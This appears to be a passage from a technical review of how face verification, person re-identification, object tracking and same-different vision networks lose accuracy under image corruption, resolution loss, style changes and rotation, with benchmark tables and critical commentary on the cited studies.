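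### Edited age, expression, pose and accessories

Changes in a person's appearance reduced accuracy less than corruptions did. Averaged over all ten appearance edits, LFW accuracy ranged from about 94.5% for SphereFace to 97.2% for AdaFace. (The averages Kang and colleagues report are slightly higher because they include the clean result.) For these edits, clean accuracy predicts average accuracy well, with a correlation of 0.98 across the 19 networks.

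Makeup lowered AdaFace's accuracy by only 0.13 points, and fringes and glasses lowered it by 0.52. Kang and colleagues conclude that accessories, a category that includes makeup, are the easiest change for face networks, but for the weaker networks this is true only of makeup. Fringes and glasses were the most harmful of the ten edits for FaceNet and SphereFace. With a fringe and reflective glasses together, FaceNet's accuracy fell to 90.43% and SphereFace's to 88.62%.

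AdaFace loses about three points on each of the eight edits to age, expression and head pose. Almost all of this loss appears at level 1, where the edit is barely visible. AdaFace scored between 96.79% and 96.86% on all eight edits at that level. Increasing the edit to level 5 lowered the score by another 1.1 points for making faces younger and by less than 0.1 for turning the head to the left.

The loss at level 1 is also nearly the same for every network. When faces were made slightly younger, all 19, from SphereFace to AdaFace, lost between 3.0 and 3.3 points. A real increase in difficulty should hurt weak networks more than strong ones, as corruptions do. The near-constant loss fits the earlier suspicion that the generator is at fault, and its size suggests that about 180 to 200 of the 6,000 pairs became unusable.

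Two other results support this explanation. The commercial services of Aliyun and Tencent lost about three points on each of the same eight edits. On CFP-FP, where the tool edited different photographs, networks lost between 0.9 and 4.2 points on the mildest version of the same edit. If the explanation is right, AdaFace loses only about one point on LFW from even the strongest edits to age, expression and pose.

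Weaker networks lost more on YTF. SphereFace fell from 86.61% to an average of 76.39% over the ten edits, while ElasticFace lost only about one point. Kang and colleagues say ArcFace and ElasticFace were especially affected on this dataset, but that doesn't match their figures.

### Commercial services

Kang and colleagues also sent the corrupted LFW pairs to face verification services from three Chinese companies, Aliyun, iFLYTEK and Tencent. On clean pairs, the services were 99.65%, 97.99% and 99.75% accurate and rejected nothing. They often rejected corrupted pairs because they found no face, and the overall accuracy in the last column counts those rejections as errors.

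| Corruption | Rejected by Aliyun | Rejected by iFLYTEK | Rejected by Tencent | Tencent, accepted samples | Tencent, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.54% | 0.03% | 0.13% | 99.56% | 99.43% |
| Defocus blur | 9.55% | 1.20% | 5.60% | 96.79% | 91.37% |
| Frost | 62.80% | 39.99% | 19.35% | 97.95% | 79.00% |
| Random occlusion | 39.91% | 29.54% | 40.36% | 98.77% | 58.91% |
| Gaussian noise | 89.96% | 71.75% | 48.87% | 95.94% | 49.05% |
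| Salt-and-pepper noise | 100.00% | 98.95% | 86.03% | 66.59% | 9.30% |

Noise seems to defeat these services mainly at face detection, a step that the open-source networks skipped because they received aligned crops.

The services did well on blur despite that disadvantage. Tencent's overall accuracy of 91.37% is higher than that of any open-source network except FaceNet. The services choose their own thresholds within a range, and Kang and colleagues picked the best one for each dataset, so the figures are probably somewhat better than a customer with a fixed threshold would get.

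Kang and colleagues rank Tencent's service first on all three measures, including accuracy on accepted samples. It leads on that last measure only because 0% was entered for Aliyun's service with salt-and-pepper noise. Over the other 19 corruptions, Aliyun's service was right on 99.2% of the samples it accepted, compared with 98.1% for Tencent's. Aliyun's service appears to reject more faces than Tencent's in exchange for fewer mistakes on those it accepts.

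Whether a rejection is better than a wrong answer depends on the use. At a passport gate, a rejection sends the traveller to an officer, while a false match lets in the wrong person. With salt-and-pepper noise, a third of the answers Tencent's service did give were wrong, so rejecting everything, as Aliyun's did, may have been safer. The edits to age, expression, pose and accessories caused no rejections.

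### A sharp face against a tiny one

Low resolution is one of the most common faults in practice, because people far from a camera occupy few pixels. *Susceptibility to Image Resolution in Face Recognition and Training Strategies* (Knoche, Hörman and Rigoll, 2022) compares equal-resolution matching, where both faces are small, with cross-resolution matching, where one is small and the other sharp.

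They trained a network with the ArcFace loss on 5.8 million images of about 87,000 people. To imitate a small face, they shrank a 112 × 112 pixel image and enlarged it back to its original size, which removes fine detail but keeps the input size the network requires. The largest changes were around the eyes, nose and mouth. For cross-resolution pairs, they shrank each image in turn and averaged the results. They refitted the threshold at every resolution.

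At 5 × 5 pixels, accuracy on LFW fell from 99.23% to 54.65%. The loss is concentrated at the smallest sizes. Knoche and colleagues also drew the size of the small face at random from three ranges:

| Width of the smaller face | Cross-resolution accuracy on LFW |
|---|---|
| 40 to 112 pixels | 99.20% |
| 10 to 40 pixels | 95.89% |
| 5 to 10 pixels | 77.57% |

Accuracy averaged 96.86% over sizes from 5 to 112 pixels. This average is high mainly because most of those sizes are large enough not to reduce accuracy.

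At very low resolutions, cross-resolution matching was less accurate than equal-resolution matching, even though one of its two images was undegraded. The distances between the embeddings explain why. With sharp faces, the average cosine distance is about 0.3 for genuine pairs and 1.0 for impostor pairs. Shrinking a face barely changes these distances above about 60 pixels. Between 60 and 20 pixels, the distance increases for genuine pairs but stays the same for impostor pairs.

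Below 20 pixels, the distance between cross-resolution images of the same person rises towards 1, the usual distance between strangers. The sharp face keeps its distinctive embedding, but the tiny face's embedding no longer lies near it. In equal-resolution pairs, all distances shrink towards 0.1 because the network gives tiny faces similar embeddings whoever they show. Genuine pairs remain slightly closer together than impostor pairs, so a refitted threshold can still tell some of them apart. The toy model of a shared direction predicts the same pattern.

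Knoche and colleagues found that a distance of about 0.6 separates genuine from impostor pairs well when the images are sharp. With the same threshold for the smallest faces, a gate would reject almost everyone in cross-resolution matching and accept almost everyone, including strangers, in equal-resolution matching.

The same pattern appeared on four other datasets, which include large differences in age and pose. Accuracy, especially in equal-resolution matching, was lowest on CPLFW, a version of LFW with large differences in head pose. However, all the small faces were made by shrinking larger images, which, according to the paper, differs from the blur of a real camera. A distant face in a surveillance frame usually has noise and compression as well, so accuracy probably collapses at higher pixel counts in real footage than it did here.

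## How much do person matching and object tracking lose?

Person re-identification, the search for a pedestrian in pictures from other cameras, is a ranking task in which each correct picture has to score higher than thousands of wrong ones.

Small pairwise errors add up when a query is compared with a large gallery. Market-1501 has 19,732 gallery images. If a random wrong image outscores a correct one once in 1,000 comparisons (an AUC of 0.999), about 20 wrong images would still rank above the correct one on average.

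In 2021, Chen and colleagues measured what corruption does to such rankings. They used the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C, its four extra ones and rain. Three of their datasets (Market-1501, CUHK03 and MSMT17) contain ordinary colour pictures, and two (RegDB and SYSU-MM01) match colour pictures with infrared ones. They tested 21 published methods, none trained on these corruptions. On Market-1501, the standard convolutional network ResNet-50 scored as follows:

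| Corrupted images | mAP | Rank-1 | mINP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.06% | 93.38% | 59.30% |
| Probe only | 26.42% | 30.52% | 14.34% |
| Gallery only | 27.00% | 77.15% | 0.39% |
| Both | 8.50% | 27.30% | 0.21% |

Corrupting the probe and corrupting the gallery lower mAP by almost the same amount, but they affect the other two metrics very differently.

### One bad probe or many bad gallery images

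Suppose corruption makes 30% of images unrecognisable, and each person has 20 pictures in the gallery. If only the gallery is corrupted, almost everyone still has at least one good picture, so Rank-1 barely changes. But 99.9% of people have at least one unrecognisable picture, which is enough to ruin mINP. If only the probes are corrupted, 30% of searches fail completely and the rest work as before, so all the metrics fall by about 30%.

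ResNet-50's results fit this explanation. With corrupted probes, it kept 33% of its clean Rank-1, 31% of its mAP and 24% of its mean inverse negative penalty (mINP). With a corrupted gallery, it kept 83% of its Rank-1, 32% of its mAP and 0.7% of its mINP. For a person with 20 gallery pictures, an inverse negative penalty of 0.39% means that the last correct picture is ranked about 5,100th.

If the explanation is right, corruption should lower Rank-1 more when each person has fewer gallery pictures. CUHK03 has about 8 per person and MSMT17 about 27. With a corrupted gallery, a method called AGW kept 52% of its Rank-1 on CUHK03 and 82% on MSMT17. The datasets also differ in other ways, so this is only a rough check.

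RegDB allows a better comparison because it can be searched in both directions and only the colour images were corrupted. When the corrupted images were the probes, AGW's Rank-1 fell from 75.78% to 45.44% and its mINP from 54.10% to 32.88%. When they were the gallery, Rank-1 fell only from 75.29% to 67.54%, but mINP fell from 52.40% to 6.00%.

Xie and Xu (2026), in *DARA*, found the same pattern in photographs of individual animals. They applied eight of the ImageNet-C corruptions and, like Chen and colleagues, drew a random type and severity for each image. These are the results for a small network, MobileNetV2, trained on clean images:

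| Animals | Rank-1, clean | Rank-1, probe corrupted | Rank-1, gallery corrupted | Rank-1, both corrupted | mINP, probe corrupted | mINP, gallery corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tigers | 92.20% | 24.17% | 56.20% | 34.29% | 8.30% | 4.73% |
| Cattle | 98.80% | 53.88% | 78.82% | 52.12% | 45.14% | 17.88% |
| Dogs | 84.60% | 29.81% | 53.17% | 26.92% | 14.72% | 3.47% |
| Sea stars | 69.30% | 19.42% | 36.83% | 23.02% | 15.27% | 7.94% |

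For tigers and sea stars, Rank-1 was higher when both the probe and the gallery were corrupted than when only the probe was. This may be because a corrupted probe lies closer to a similarly corrupted picture of the same animal than to any clean one. The rest of the ranking still got worse. For tigers, mAP fell from 17.37% to 11.25% when the gallery was corrupted too.

### Severity and type of corruption

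Chen and colleagues report results by severity for CIL, a version of ResNet-50 that they designed to resist corruption, so ordinary networks would probably do worse.

| Severity level | mAP | Rank-1 | mINP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84.04% | 93.38% | 57.90% |
| 1 | 57.05% | 80.81% | 15.74% |
| 2 | 39.97% | 69.09% | 5.21% |
| 3 | 30.33% | 59.41% | 2.84% |
| 4 | 17.22% | 43.40% | 0.86% |
| 5 | 9.60% | 30.10% | 0.35% |

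Both the probe and gallery images were almost certainly corrupted here. The average mAP over the five levels is 30.8%, which is close to CIL's 28.03% with both corrupted and far below its 52.53% with only the probe corrupted.

The decline starts at much milder corruption than it did for faces. CIL loses 27 points of mAP at level 1, while the five face networks compared earlier lost less than two points of accuracy under the mildest Gaussian noise. Much of the difference probably comes from the metrics, since accuracy only requires a face verifier to put each pair on the right side of a threshold.

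Altered saturation (18.43% mAP), reduced contrast (19.29%) and fog (24.78%) did the most harm. Chen and colleagues attribute this to interference with colour. Altered saturation barely harmed face networks, but clothing colour is an obvious clue to a distant pedestrian's identity. Zoom blur (71.79%) and pixelation (66.00%) did the least harm.

When the probe and the gallery had the same type of corruption, CIL averaged 45.7% mAP and 69.4% Rank-1 over the 20 types, compared with 28.03% and 55.57% when each image had its own random type. Matching therefore seems much easier when two cameras have the same fault than when they have different ones. In a mixed gallery, a foggy probe may look more like foggy pictures of strangers than like a noisy picture of the right person.

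### Which networks lose least?

Accuracy on clean images only weakly predicted accuracy on corrupted ones. Chen and colleagues list both clean and corrupted results on Market-1501 for 20 of the 21 methods, and the correlation between the two mAPs is about 0.3. LUPerson, from 2020, scored 90.32% on clean images and 10.37% on corrupted ones, while PCB, from 2017, scored 82.19% and 12.72%. Small gaps between methods mean little, though, because two of the paper's tables give different corrupted mAPs for the same method, BoT (8.42% and 6.60%).

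Some of the methods aim to handle other kinds of variation, but this did not make them notably robust to corruption:

| Method | Variation it addresses | mAP, clean | mAP, both sides corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPM | Occlusion | 81.43% | 10.15% |
| Pyramid | Badly placed crops | 87.50% | 12.75% |
| BDB | Lighting | 85.47% | 10.95% |
| DG-Net | Style | 86.09% | 9.96% |
| F-LGPR | Adversarial attacks | 88.22% | 9.08% |

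The average corrupted mAP of all 20 methods was 11.6%. The clear exception was TransReID, with 27.38%. No other method reached 15%.

TransReID is a transformer, a type of network that divides an image into patches and combines information from all of them in every layer. Convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 start by combining neighbouring pixels. Chen and colleagues compared several networks of both kinds:

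| Network | Type | Weights (millions) | mAP, clean | mAP, both sides corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 23.5 | 85.06% | 8.50% |
| ResNet-50-ibn | Convolutional | 23.5 | 86.55% | 13.90% |
| ResNeXt-101-ibn | Convolutional | 42.1 | 89.05% | 21.65% |
| DeiT-S | Transformer | 22.3 | 83.90% | 19.30% |
| ViT-S | Transformer | 47.8 | 82.42% | 18.06% |
| ViT-B | Transformer | 85.6 | 87.11% | 25.84% |

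DeiT-S is slightly smaller than ResNet-50 and slightly worse on clean images, but its mAP on corrupted images is more than twice as high, so size alone doesn't explain the transformers' advantage. But ResNeXt-101-ibn outperformed both small transformers, and a different kind of normalisation ("ibn") closed about half the gap between ResNet-50 and DeiT-S.

Tran and Nguyen (2026) found the opposite in *Benchmarking UAV-based Vehicle Re-Identification under Simulated Weather Conditions*, where they added artificial fog and rain to drone pictures of vehicles. They tested a convolutional version (ResNet-50) and a transformer version (ViT-B/16) of one method, CLIP-ReID. The transformer lost more mAP on all five test sets, in both fog and rain. On the largest test set, fog lowered mAP from 95.2% to 91.2% for ResNet-50 and from 91.4% to 81.7% for the transformer. Rain lowered it to 86.8% and 78.7%,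 respectively.

Tran and Nguyen trained and tested each network in the same weather, whereas Chen and colleagues tested on corruptions that were new to the networks. That may be why the losses in Tran and Nguyen's tests are so much smaller and why the ranking differs. A network that handles unfamiliar corruption better may not keep its advantage once every network has trained on that corruption. Tran and Nguyen suggest that the convolutional version was also better suited to the amount of drone data, which would fit its lead on clean images.

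A large distance between the probe and the top result can indicate a wrong match. According to *In PRAISE of Attributes* (2026), the share of wrong top results on Market-1501 rose fairly steadily with this distance. The distance could be a less reliable indicator when both the probe and gallery images are corrupted, because the embeddings of different people may then move closer together.

### How a tracking error carries over

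A siamese tracker follows one object through a video, given its position in the first frame. *Visual Object Tracking with Discriminative Filters and Siamese Networks* (Javed, Danelljan and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual design, in which one branch embeds the template, a small picture of the target, and the other embeds a search region in the new frame. The network computes a similarity score for each location in the region and takes the highest-scoring location as the target's new position. These trackers are known to confuse the target with similar-looking objects nearby, and corruption can make this worse by hiding the details that distinguish the target.

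In person re-identification, a failed search does not affect the next one. A tracker, however, usually centres its next search region on the position it just found. If it confuses one car with another, the next region surrounds the wrong car, and the right one may soon be outside it.

The template can pass on errors too. SiamFC, an early siamese tracker, takes the template from the first frame and never changes it. Later mistakes can't contaminate this template, but if the first frame is blurred, every comparison uses a blurred template. Other trackers update the template with a running average:

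new template = (1 − γ) · old template + γ · latest picture of the target.

With γ = 0.1, a tracker that has switched to the wrong object replaces more than half of its template within seven frames, since 0.9⁷ is about 0.48. Javed and colleagues write that trackers with this kind of update cannot recover from drift, and that never updating the template remains "surprisingly robust".

Tracking scores reflect these accumulated errors. In the common one-pass test, the tracker starts in the first frame and runs to the end without being reset. If it loses the target after 100 of 1,000 frames and never finds it again, it fails in 90% of the frames, even if a single bad comparison made it lose the target.

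### Tracking from a drone

The blurry videos in older tracking datasets show different targets and scenes from the sharp ones, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of blur. *Effects of Blur and Deblurring to Visual Object Tracking* (2019) instead averaged different numbers of frames from high-speed videos to produce several levels of motion blur for the same scene.

In *Benchmarking the Robustness of UAV Tracking Against Common Corruptions*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to 18 corruptions of drone footage: five kinds of weather, five sensor faults, four kinds of blur and four combinations. They took 193 videos from two existing datasets and corrupted every frame, including the first, which damaged the template too. Applying 18 corruptions at three severity levels should give 54 versions of each video, but they report 51, for a total of 9,843 corrupted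 videos.

The main metric, success, is based on the overlap between the predicted box and the true one. It is the share of frames in which the overlap exceeds a threshold, averaged over thresholds from 0 to 1. The table shows six of the 12 trackers, with corrupted scores averaged over the 18 corruptions:

| Tracker | Design | Success, clean | Success, corrupted | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
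| SiamRPN++ | Siamese, convolutional | 60.4 | 48.9 | 19.1% |
| SiamBAN | Siamese, convolutional | 61.0 | 49.2 | 19.4% |
| SiamAPN++ | Siamese, convolutional | 57.9 | 41.2 | 28.9% |
| ToMP | Convolutional and transformer | 67.1 | 54.9 | 18.1% |
| OSTrack | Transformer | 69.3 | 56.5 | 18.4% |
| Aba-ViTrack | Transformer | 65.8 | 52.0 | 20.9% |

In Liu and colleagues' results, ToMP has a slightly smaller drop than OSTrack, although they write that OSTrack has the smallest. They take OSTrack's result as a sign that transformers help against corruption, but the siamese SiamRPN++ loses less than the transformer Aba-ViTrack. OSTrack scores highest on corrupted videos mainly because it also scores highest on clean ones. It isn't strictly a siamese network, because it processes the template and the search region together, like the merged-input networks described at the start.

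Most trackers designed for drones lost more than general trackers did. All seven general trackers lost between 18.1% and 21.0%, while four of the five drone trackers, including SiamAPN++ but not Aba-ViTrack, lost between 23.4% and 29.2%. Drone trackers have to run fast on limited hardware, which may have made them less robust. The gap is especially large for some corruptions. For example, low contrast reduced success by 36% for SiamAPN++ and by 10% for SiamRPN++, a general tracker.

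Zoom blur was by far the most harmful corruption for the trackers, with an average drop of 68%, although it was the least harmful for CIL in person re-identification. Zoom blur smears the edges of a picture and leaves the centre fairly sharp. A pedestrian fills the middle of a cropped picture, while a drone's target can be small and far from the centre. The benchmark also makes the blur zoom in and out during the video. If this shifts the target but not the boxes marking its true position, a tracker can lose points for following the target correctly. This could explain why all 12 trackers, good and bad, scored between 14.4 and 22.9, but the paper doesn't say whether the boxes were adjusted.

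Combined corruptions can do more harm than their separate effects suggest:

| Corruption | Average drop in success |
|---|---|
| Rain | 3.3% |
| Defocus blur | 13.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 20.3% |
| Rain and defocus blur | 19.1% |
| Defocus blur and noise | 36.3% |
| Rain and noise | 39.1% |
| Rain, defocus blur and noise | 51.3% |

Rain alone causes little loss, but adding it to noise almost doubles the loss from noise alone. Defocus blur and noise together cause a drop close to the sum of the drops each causes alone. Testing one corruption at a time may therefore underestimate the losses on a wet evening, when rain and poor light occur together.

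Liu and colleagues also point to failures in which a tracker mistakes another object for the target and errors accumulate. They don't measure how much of the loss comes from these failures. Restarting the trackers at regular intervals would help separate frames where corruption makes the comparison fail from frames where the tracker is already searching in the wrong place.

*DISTRACT* (Zlotnikov and Ben-Shahar, 2026), a newer benchmark, distinguishes losing the target from following the wrong object. For each frame, it records whether the tracker's prediction falls on the target, on a chosen distractor or elsewhere, or is missing. The first frame stays clean, and later frames are corrupted with blur, noise, pixelation or compression at five levels. This corruption is one-sided, as in a search with a clean gallery, whereas Liu and colleagues also corrupted the template. Neither study compared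 the two designs on the same videos, so their results don't show how much a corrupted template adds to the loss.

The five trackers in *DISTRACT* also accept a written description of the target, which could help when the image is corrupted because the corruption doesn't affect the text. Zlotnikov and Ben-Shahar tested whether the trackers use the text by replacing the correct description with a description of the distractor. Averaged over the severity range, this changed the share of frames in which the tracker was on the target by up to about 9 percentage points for Molmo2 and 7 for JointNLT. For the other three trackers, no change of description changed the share by more than about 2 points. Even for Molmo2 and JointNLT, some effects of the text shrank as the images got worse, and others didn't change significantly.

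## Does a learned judgement of sameness survive a change of style or a rotation?

Noise and blur remove information from an image, but a change of style or a rotation can leave every line sharp and still produce an image unlike any in the training set. Face networks lose only a few points of accuracy when software edits a person's age or head pose, but they have trained on huge numbers of faces. Handwriting, abstract shapes and block figures allow stricter tests because researchers can choose exactly which styles and views a network learns from.

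Some of these experiments use a siamese network, which receives two images in separate branches. Most research on abstract shapes instead gives a single network one image containing two objects, and the network answers "same" or "different". *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* explains that such a network has to form a description of each object and then classify the relation between the two descriptions. A siamese network receives the objects already separated, so we learn little about it when a one-image network fails by mixing up the two objects. But if the one-image network fails because it describes unfamiliar shapes poorly, a siamese network could fail for the same reason.

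### Handwriting

*SigNet* (Dey, Dutta and colleagues, 2017) trained siamese networks with the contrastive loss on signature images from five datasets. One, GPDS Synthetic, consists of computer-generated signatures of invented people. Each impostor pair combined a genuine signature with a forgery. The people in the test pairs did not appear in the training data.

| Dataset | People in training | People in test | Accuracy |
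|---|---|---|---|
| CEDAR | 50 | 5 | 100.00% |
| GPDS300 | 150 | 150 | 76.83% |
| GPDS Synthetic | 3,200 | 800 | 77.76% |
| Bengali | 50 | 50 | 86.11% |
| Hindi | 100 | 60 | 84.64% |

These accuracies are somewhat optimistic, because Dey and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on the test pairs. The perfect score on CEDAR also comes from only five people.

Dey and colleagues then tested each network on the other datasets. On every dataset, the network trained on that dataset did best. The networks trained on GPDS300 and GPDS Synthetic had the best averages across datasets, which they attribute to the size and diversity of those two datasets. If they refitted the threshold here too, the worse results on other datasets mean that the distances for genuine signatures and forgeries overlapped more.

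A change of script explains part of this. The Bengali and Hindi signatures look like ordinary text and contain full names, while those in the other three datasets mostly combine a few letters with initials. But even among those three, which are similar in style, each network did best on the dataset it was trained on. A test across datasets doesn't isolate handwriting style, because the datasets differ in other ways. For example, CEDAR contains greyscale images, GPDS300 contains pure black and white ones, and the forgeries came from different sources.

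The choice of impostor pairs had a large effect even within one dataset. When Dey and colleagues trained a network on GPDS300 with other people's signatures as the impostors, it was only 65.36% accurate on skilled forgeries, compared with 76.83% for a network trained on forgeries. The second network was 79.19% accurate when tested with other people's signatures as the impostors. This is low for telling two people's names apart, though Dey and colleagues consider it good performance.

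Koch, Zemel and Salakhutdinov (2015) trained a siamese network on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, and reached 92.0% accuracy on characters it had not seen. Their abstract, which BITS NNFL's *Siamese Networks for One Shot Recognition* reproduces, describes generalisation to "entirely new classes from unknown distributions". They also tested the network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. MNIST differs from Omniglot both in its characters and in how people wrote and scanned them, so this test can't separate the effect of style from that of new characters.

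### Separating the two objects

Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018) compared one-image networks with siamese networks on PSVRT, a set of abstract-shape puzzles whose complexity the experimenter can adjust. According to *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, the one-image networks quickly had trouble with same-different puzzles as complexity increased. A siamese network that received each shape in its own branch solved the puzzles. *Evaluating the Progress of Deep Learning for Visual Relational Concepts* (2020) reports that the siamese network handled same-different puzzles about as well as puzzles about the objects' positions, which are usually much easier for networks.

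The same group had reported a similar result in *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks* (2018), where a network that received each item in a separate channel learned the task easily. They interpret the separate channels as a stand-in for attention, which lets people pick out one object at a time. A siamese network also needs each object picked out before it can compare them, just as a face detector crops the face before verification.

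These experiments show that separating the objects makes the task easier to learn, but they don't show that what the network learns carries over to another style. Separation isn't necessary for learning, either. *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?* (Puebla and Bowers, 2022) describes later work in which ResNet-50, a much deeper network, learned a same-different puzzle from whole images.

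### New styles of shape

Puebla and Bowers went on to test such networks on new styles. They trained them on 28,000 images, each with two random outlines that were either identical or different. They then tested them on the original style and nine new ones, in which the rule stayed the same but the shapes were, for example, filled in or drawn in colour. For a ResNet-50 pretrained on photographs, the AUC was above 0.9 on the original style and fell into three bands on the others:

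| AUC | Styles |
|---|---|
| 0.8 or higher | irregular polygons, regular polygons, open outlines |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | wider lines, scrambled shapes |
| 0.7 or lower | random colours, filled shapes, bent lines, arrows |

The AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a misplaced cut-off alone can't explain these failures. Networks with 18 to 152 layers showed the same overall pattern.

Impostor pairs are also harder in some of the new styles. Two random outlines differ almost everywhere, but an impostor pair in the bent-line style is a shape and its mirror image, and in the arrow style the two shapes differ in which way the heads point. In the scrambled style, the pair is a polygon and a rearranged version of it. A network trained on random outlines never had to notice such differences.

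More varied training helped, but not on every style. When Puebla and Bowers trained networks on nine styles and tested them on the tenth, all the networks still did poorly on bent lines and only marginally better on arrows. The best network, a relation network that compares every part of the image with every other part, reached at least 0.8 on the remaining styles.

They also built a siamese version that received each shape in a separate branch. Puebla and Bowers (2024) later wrote in *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks* that this partially improved performance on new styles but left it "far from optimal". Mixing up the two objects therefore explains some of the failures in the one-image design, but the other failures remain in a siamese network.

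The 2024 paper used 13 new styles. Nine were those described above. The other four, which also come from the 2022 study, were rectangles, straight lines, connected squares and connected circles, where the two shapes in a "different" pair may differ only in length or in which corner joins them. The paper tested six networks designed or expected to pick out individual objects, along with ResNet-50. It also included a matching task, in which the network has to decide which of two candidates is identical to a third shape. Guessing gives 50% in both tasks. These are the average accuracies on the 13 new styles:

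| Network | How it works | Same-different | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ordinary convolutional network | 68.9% | 65.1% |
| GAMR | moves its attention around and stores what it finds | 79.8% | 81.2% |
| OCRA | takes a series of glimpses | 75.9% | 86.4% |
| OCRAbs | assigns objects to slots and compares the slots | 73.9% | 83.4% |
| CLIP-ViT | transformer pretrained on images and captions | 72.7% | 72.2% |
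| RViT | transformer applied repeatedly to its own output | 67.5% | 81.7% |
| SA-RN | slots followed by a relation network | 67.2% | 81.7% |

ResNet-50 scored 99% on the original style in both tasks, so its losses on the new styles are about 30 points or more.

The matching task is like a search in a gallery of two, where only the order of the similarities matters. The same-different task also needs a threshold that works in the new style. The six object-based networks averaged 81.1% on matching and 72.8% on same-different, so part of their drop in accuracy may come from a threshold that no longer fits. But ResNet-50 did slightly worse on matching than on same-different, and the 2022 AUCs show that the scores can also be in the wrong order.

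Maps of which pixels influenced the answers showed that most of the object-based networks focused on the shapes, even in unfamiliar styles, but still often misjudged whether they were the same. Training on nine styles together and testing on rectangles, straight lines and the two kinds of connected shape didn't solve the problem. *A brain-inspired object-based attention network for multiobject recognition and visual reasoning* had already tested OCRA with nine training styles and four new ones. OCRA again outperformed an ordinary network, but Puebla and Bowers describe its performance on new styles as limited.

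### Outlines as training material

Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, got much better results with the one-image design. They used four kinds of object: random outlines, handwritten Omniglot characters, shapes with colour and texture, and photographs of real objects. Each image showed two objects, which counted as the same only if they matched pixel for pixel. The researchers fine-tuned pretrained networks on 6,400 images of one kind and tested them on new objects of all four kinds.

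The best network was a transformer pretrained with CLIP. The table gives its median accuracy over five training runs:

| Fine-tuned on | Outlines | Characters | Coloured shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines | 99.6% | 97.7% | 99.1% | 96.7% |
| Characters | 55.3% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 91.2% |
| Coloured shapes | 50.0% | 55.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Photographs | 50.0% | 68.0% | 99.8% | 100% |

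A network fine-tuned on outlines transferred to the other three kinds of image, while one fine-tuned on photographs performed at chance on outlines. The architecture, pretraining and number of fine-tuning images were the same, so the difference comes from what the images contained. One of the five runs on outlines transferred much less well, which the median does not show. A ResNet-50 pretrained with CLIP transferred less well from outlines, with accuracies of 82% to 87% on the other three kinds.

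A network trained on coloured shapes or photographs can compare colour and texture and largely ignore shape. Tartaglini and colleagues tested this with pairs that had the same colour and texture but different shapes. After fine-tuning on coloured shapes, the transformer called 89% of these pairs "same", compared with 2% when the training shapes were plain grey. Similarly, when Hadsell and colleagues trained siamese networks on handwritten 4s and 9s, the training pairs determined which differences the embedding ignored.

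Pixel-for-pixel identity is an unusually narrow kind of sameness. It also means that both objects always have the same style, as in two-sided corruption, so these results don't cover one-sided changes, such as a drawing paired with a photograph. The closest test used 1,024 computer-generated scenes with two objects on a table. Even when the objects were the same, they were turned to different angles and lit differently. Without further training, the CLIP transformers were 80% to 90% accurate. However, the test used only 16 objects, which differed in colour and texture as well as shape, so it didn't require a careful comparison of shapes.

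Puebla and Bowers object that Tartaglini and colleagues left out four of the hardest styles. In their own test, a transformer with the same pretraining averaged only 72.7% over all 13 styles after training on outlines (see the table above). The two studies also used different image sizes and line widths, so the missing styles may not account for the whole gap. There is good evidence for near-perfect transfer to some styles, but not for transfer to every style.

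### Learning from many small tasks

Small convolutional networks can also transfer between styles if the training procedure rewards such transfer. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025) used ten styles from the 2022 study and networks with two, four or six convolutional layers. With ordinary training on all ten styles, the networks mostly stayed at 50% accuracy, even on new examples of those styles.

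The researchers then used the same data for meta-learning, which trains a network to adapt quickly. They divided the data into small tasks, each in a single style, with 4 to 10 labelled practice images and 3 test images. For each task, the network's weights θ take a step that reduces the loss L on the practice images:

φ = θ − α∇L(θ),

where α sets the size of the step. The procedure then changes θ so that the adapted weights φ do better on the test images. Features that help only with the practice images bring no benefit.

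With six layers, accuracy was almost perfect on the ten training styles. Gupta and colleagues then left one style at a time out of training and tested on it. Accuracy was about 95% or higher on seven of the ten styles, but lower on arrows, bent lines and scrambled shapes. It was lowest on bent lines, though still consistently above chance.

This is strong evidence that a small convolutional network can represent sameness in more than one style. But the test seems to keep the same format as training, which would give the network 4 to 10 labelled examples of the new style before it answers, whereas Puebla and Bowers gave their networks none. The equivalent for a siamese system would be to collect a few labelled pairs from a new camera or script and use them to adjust both the embedding and the threshold.

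### A twin network that compares shapes

Kellman, Baker and colleagues (2025) returned to the two-branch design in *Learning Same-Different Relations of Visual Properties*. They expected it to generalise better because comparison is part of its structure. Their network had two AlexNet branches pretrained on photographs and learned to compare objects that varied in colour, texture and shape. In each condition, two of the three properties mattered, and a pair counted as "same" if it matched on either one.

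On new colours, textures and shapes, the network's highest accuracy was 62%, when only colour and texture mattered. No other result was above 55%. People who had practised on 256 pairs reached about 80%. They learned the conditions involving shape better than the one with only colour and texture, whereas the network did the opposite.

The either-or rule makes this a hard test for embeddings. Two objects with the same colour but completely different textures count as "same", although a network that places similar objects close together might reasonably put them far apart. The poor results may therefore partly reflect the rule, but they do suggest that two branches alone don't make a network good at comparing shapes.

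### Rotation in the plane and in depth

Turning a picture on the table moves its parts without hiding any, while turning a solid object in depth changes its outline, hides some surfaces and reveals others. Psychologists have studied rotation since the 1970s with figures made of cubes. People see two figures from different angles and decide whether they are the same or mirror images. Mirror images make difficult impostor pairs because they have the same parts.

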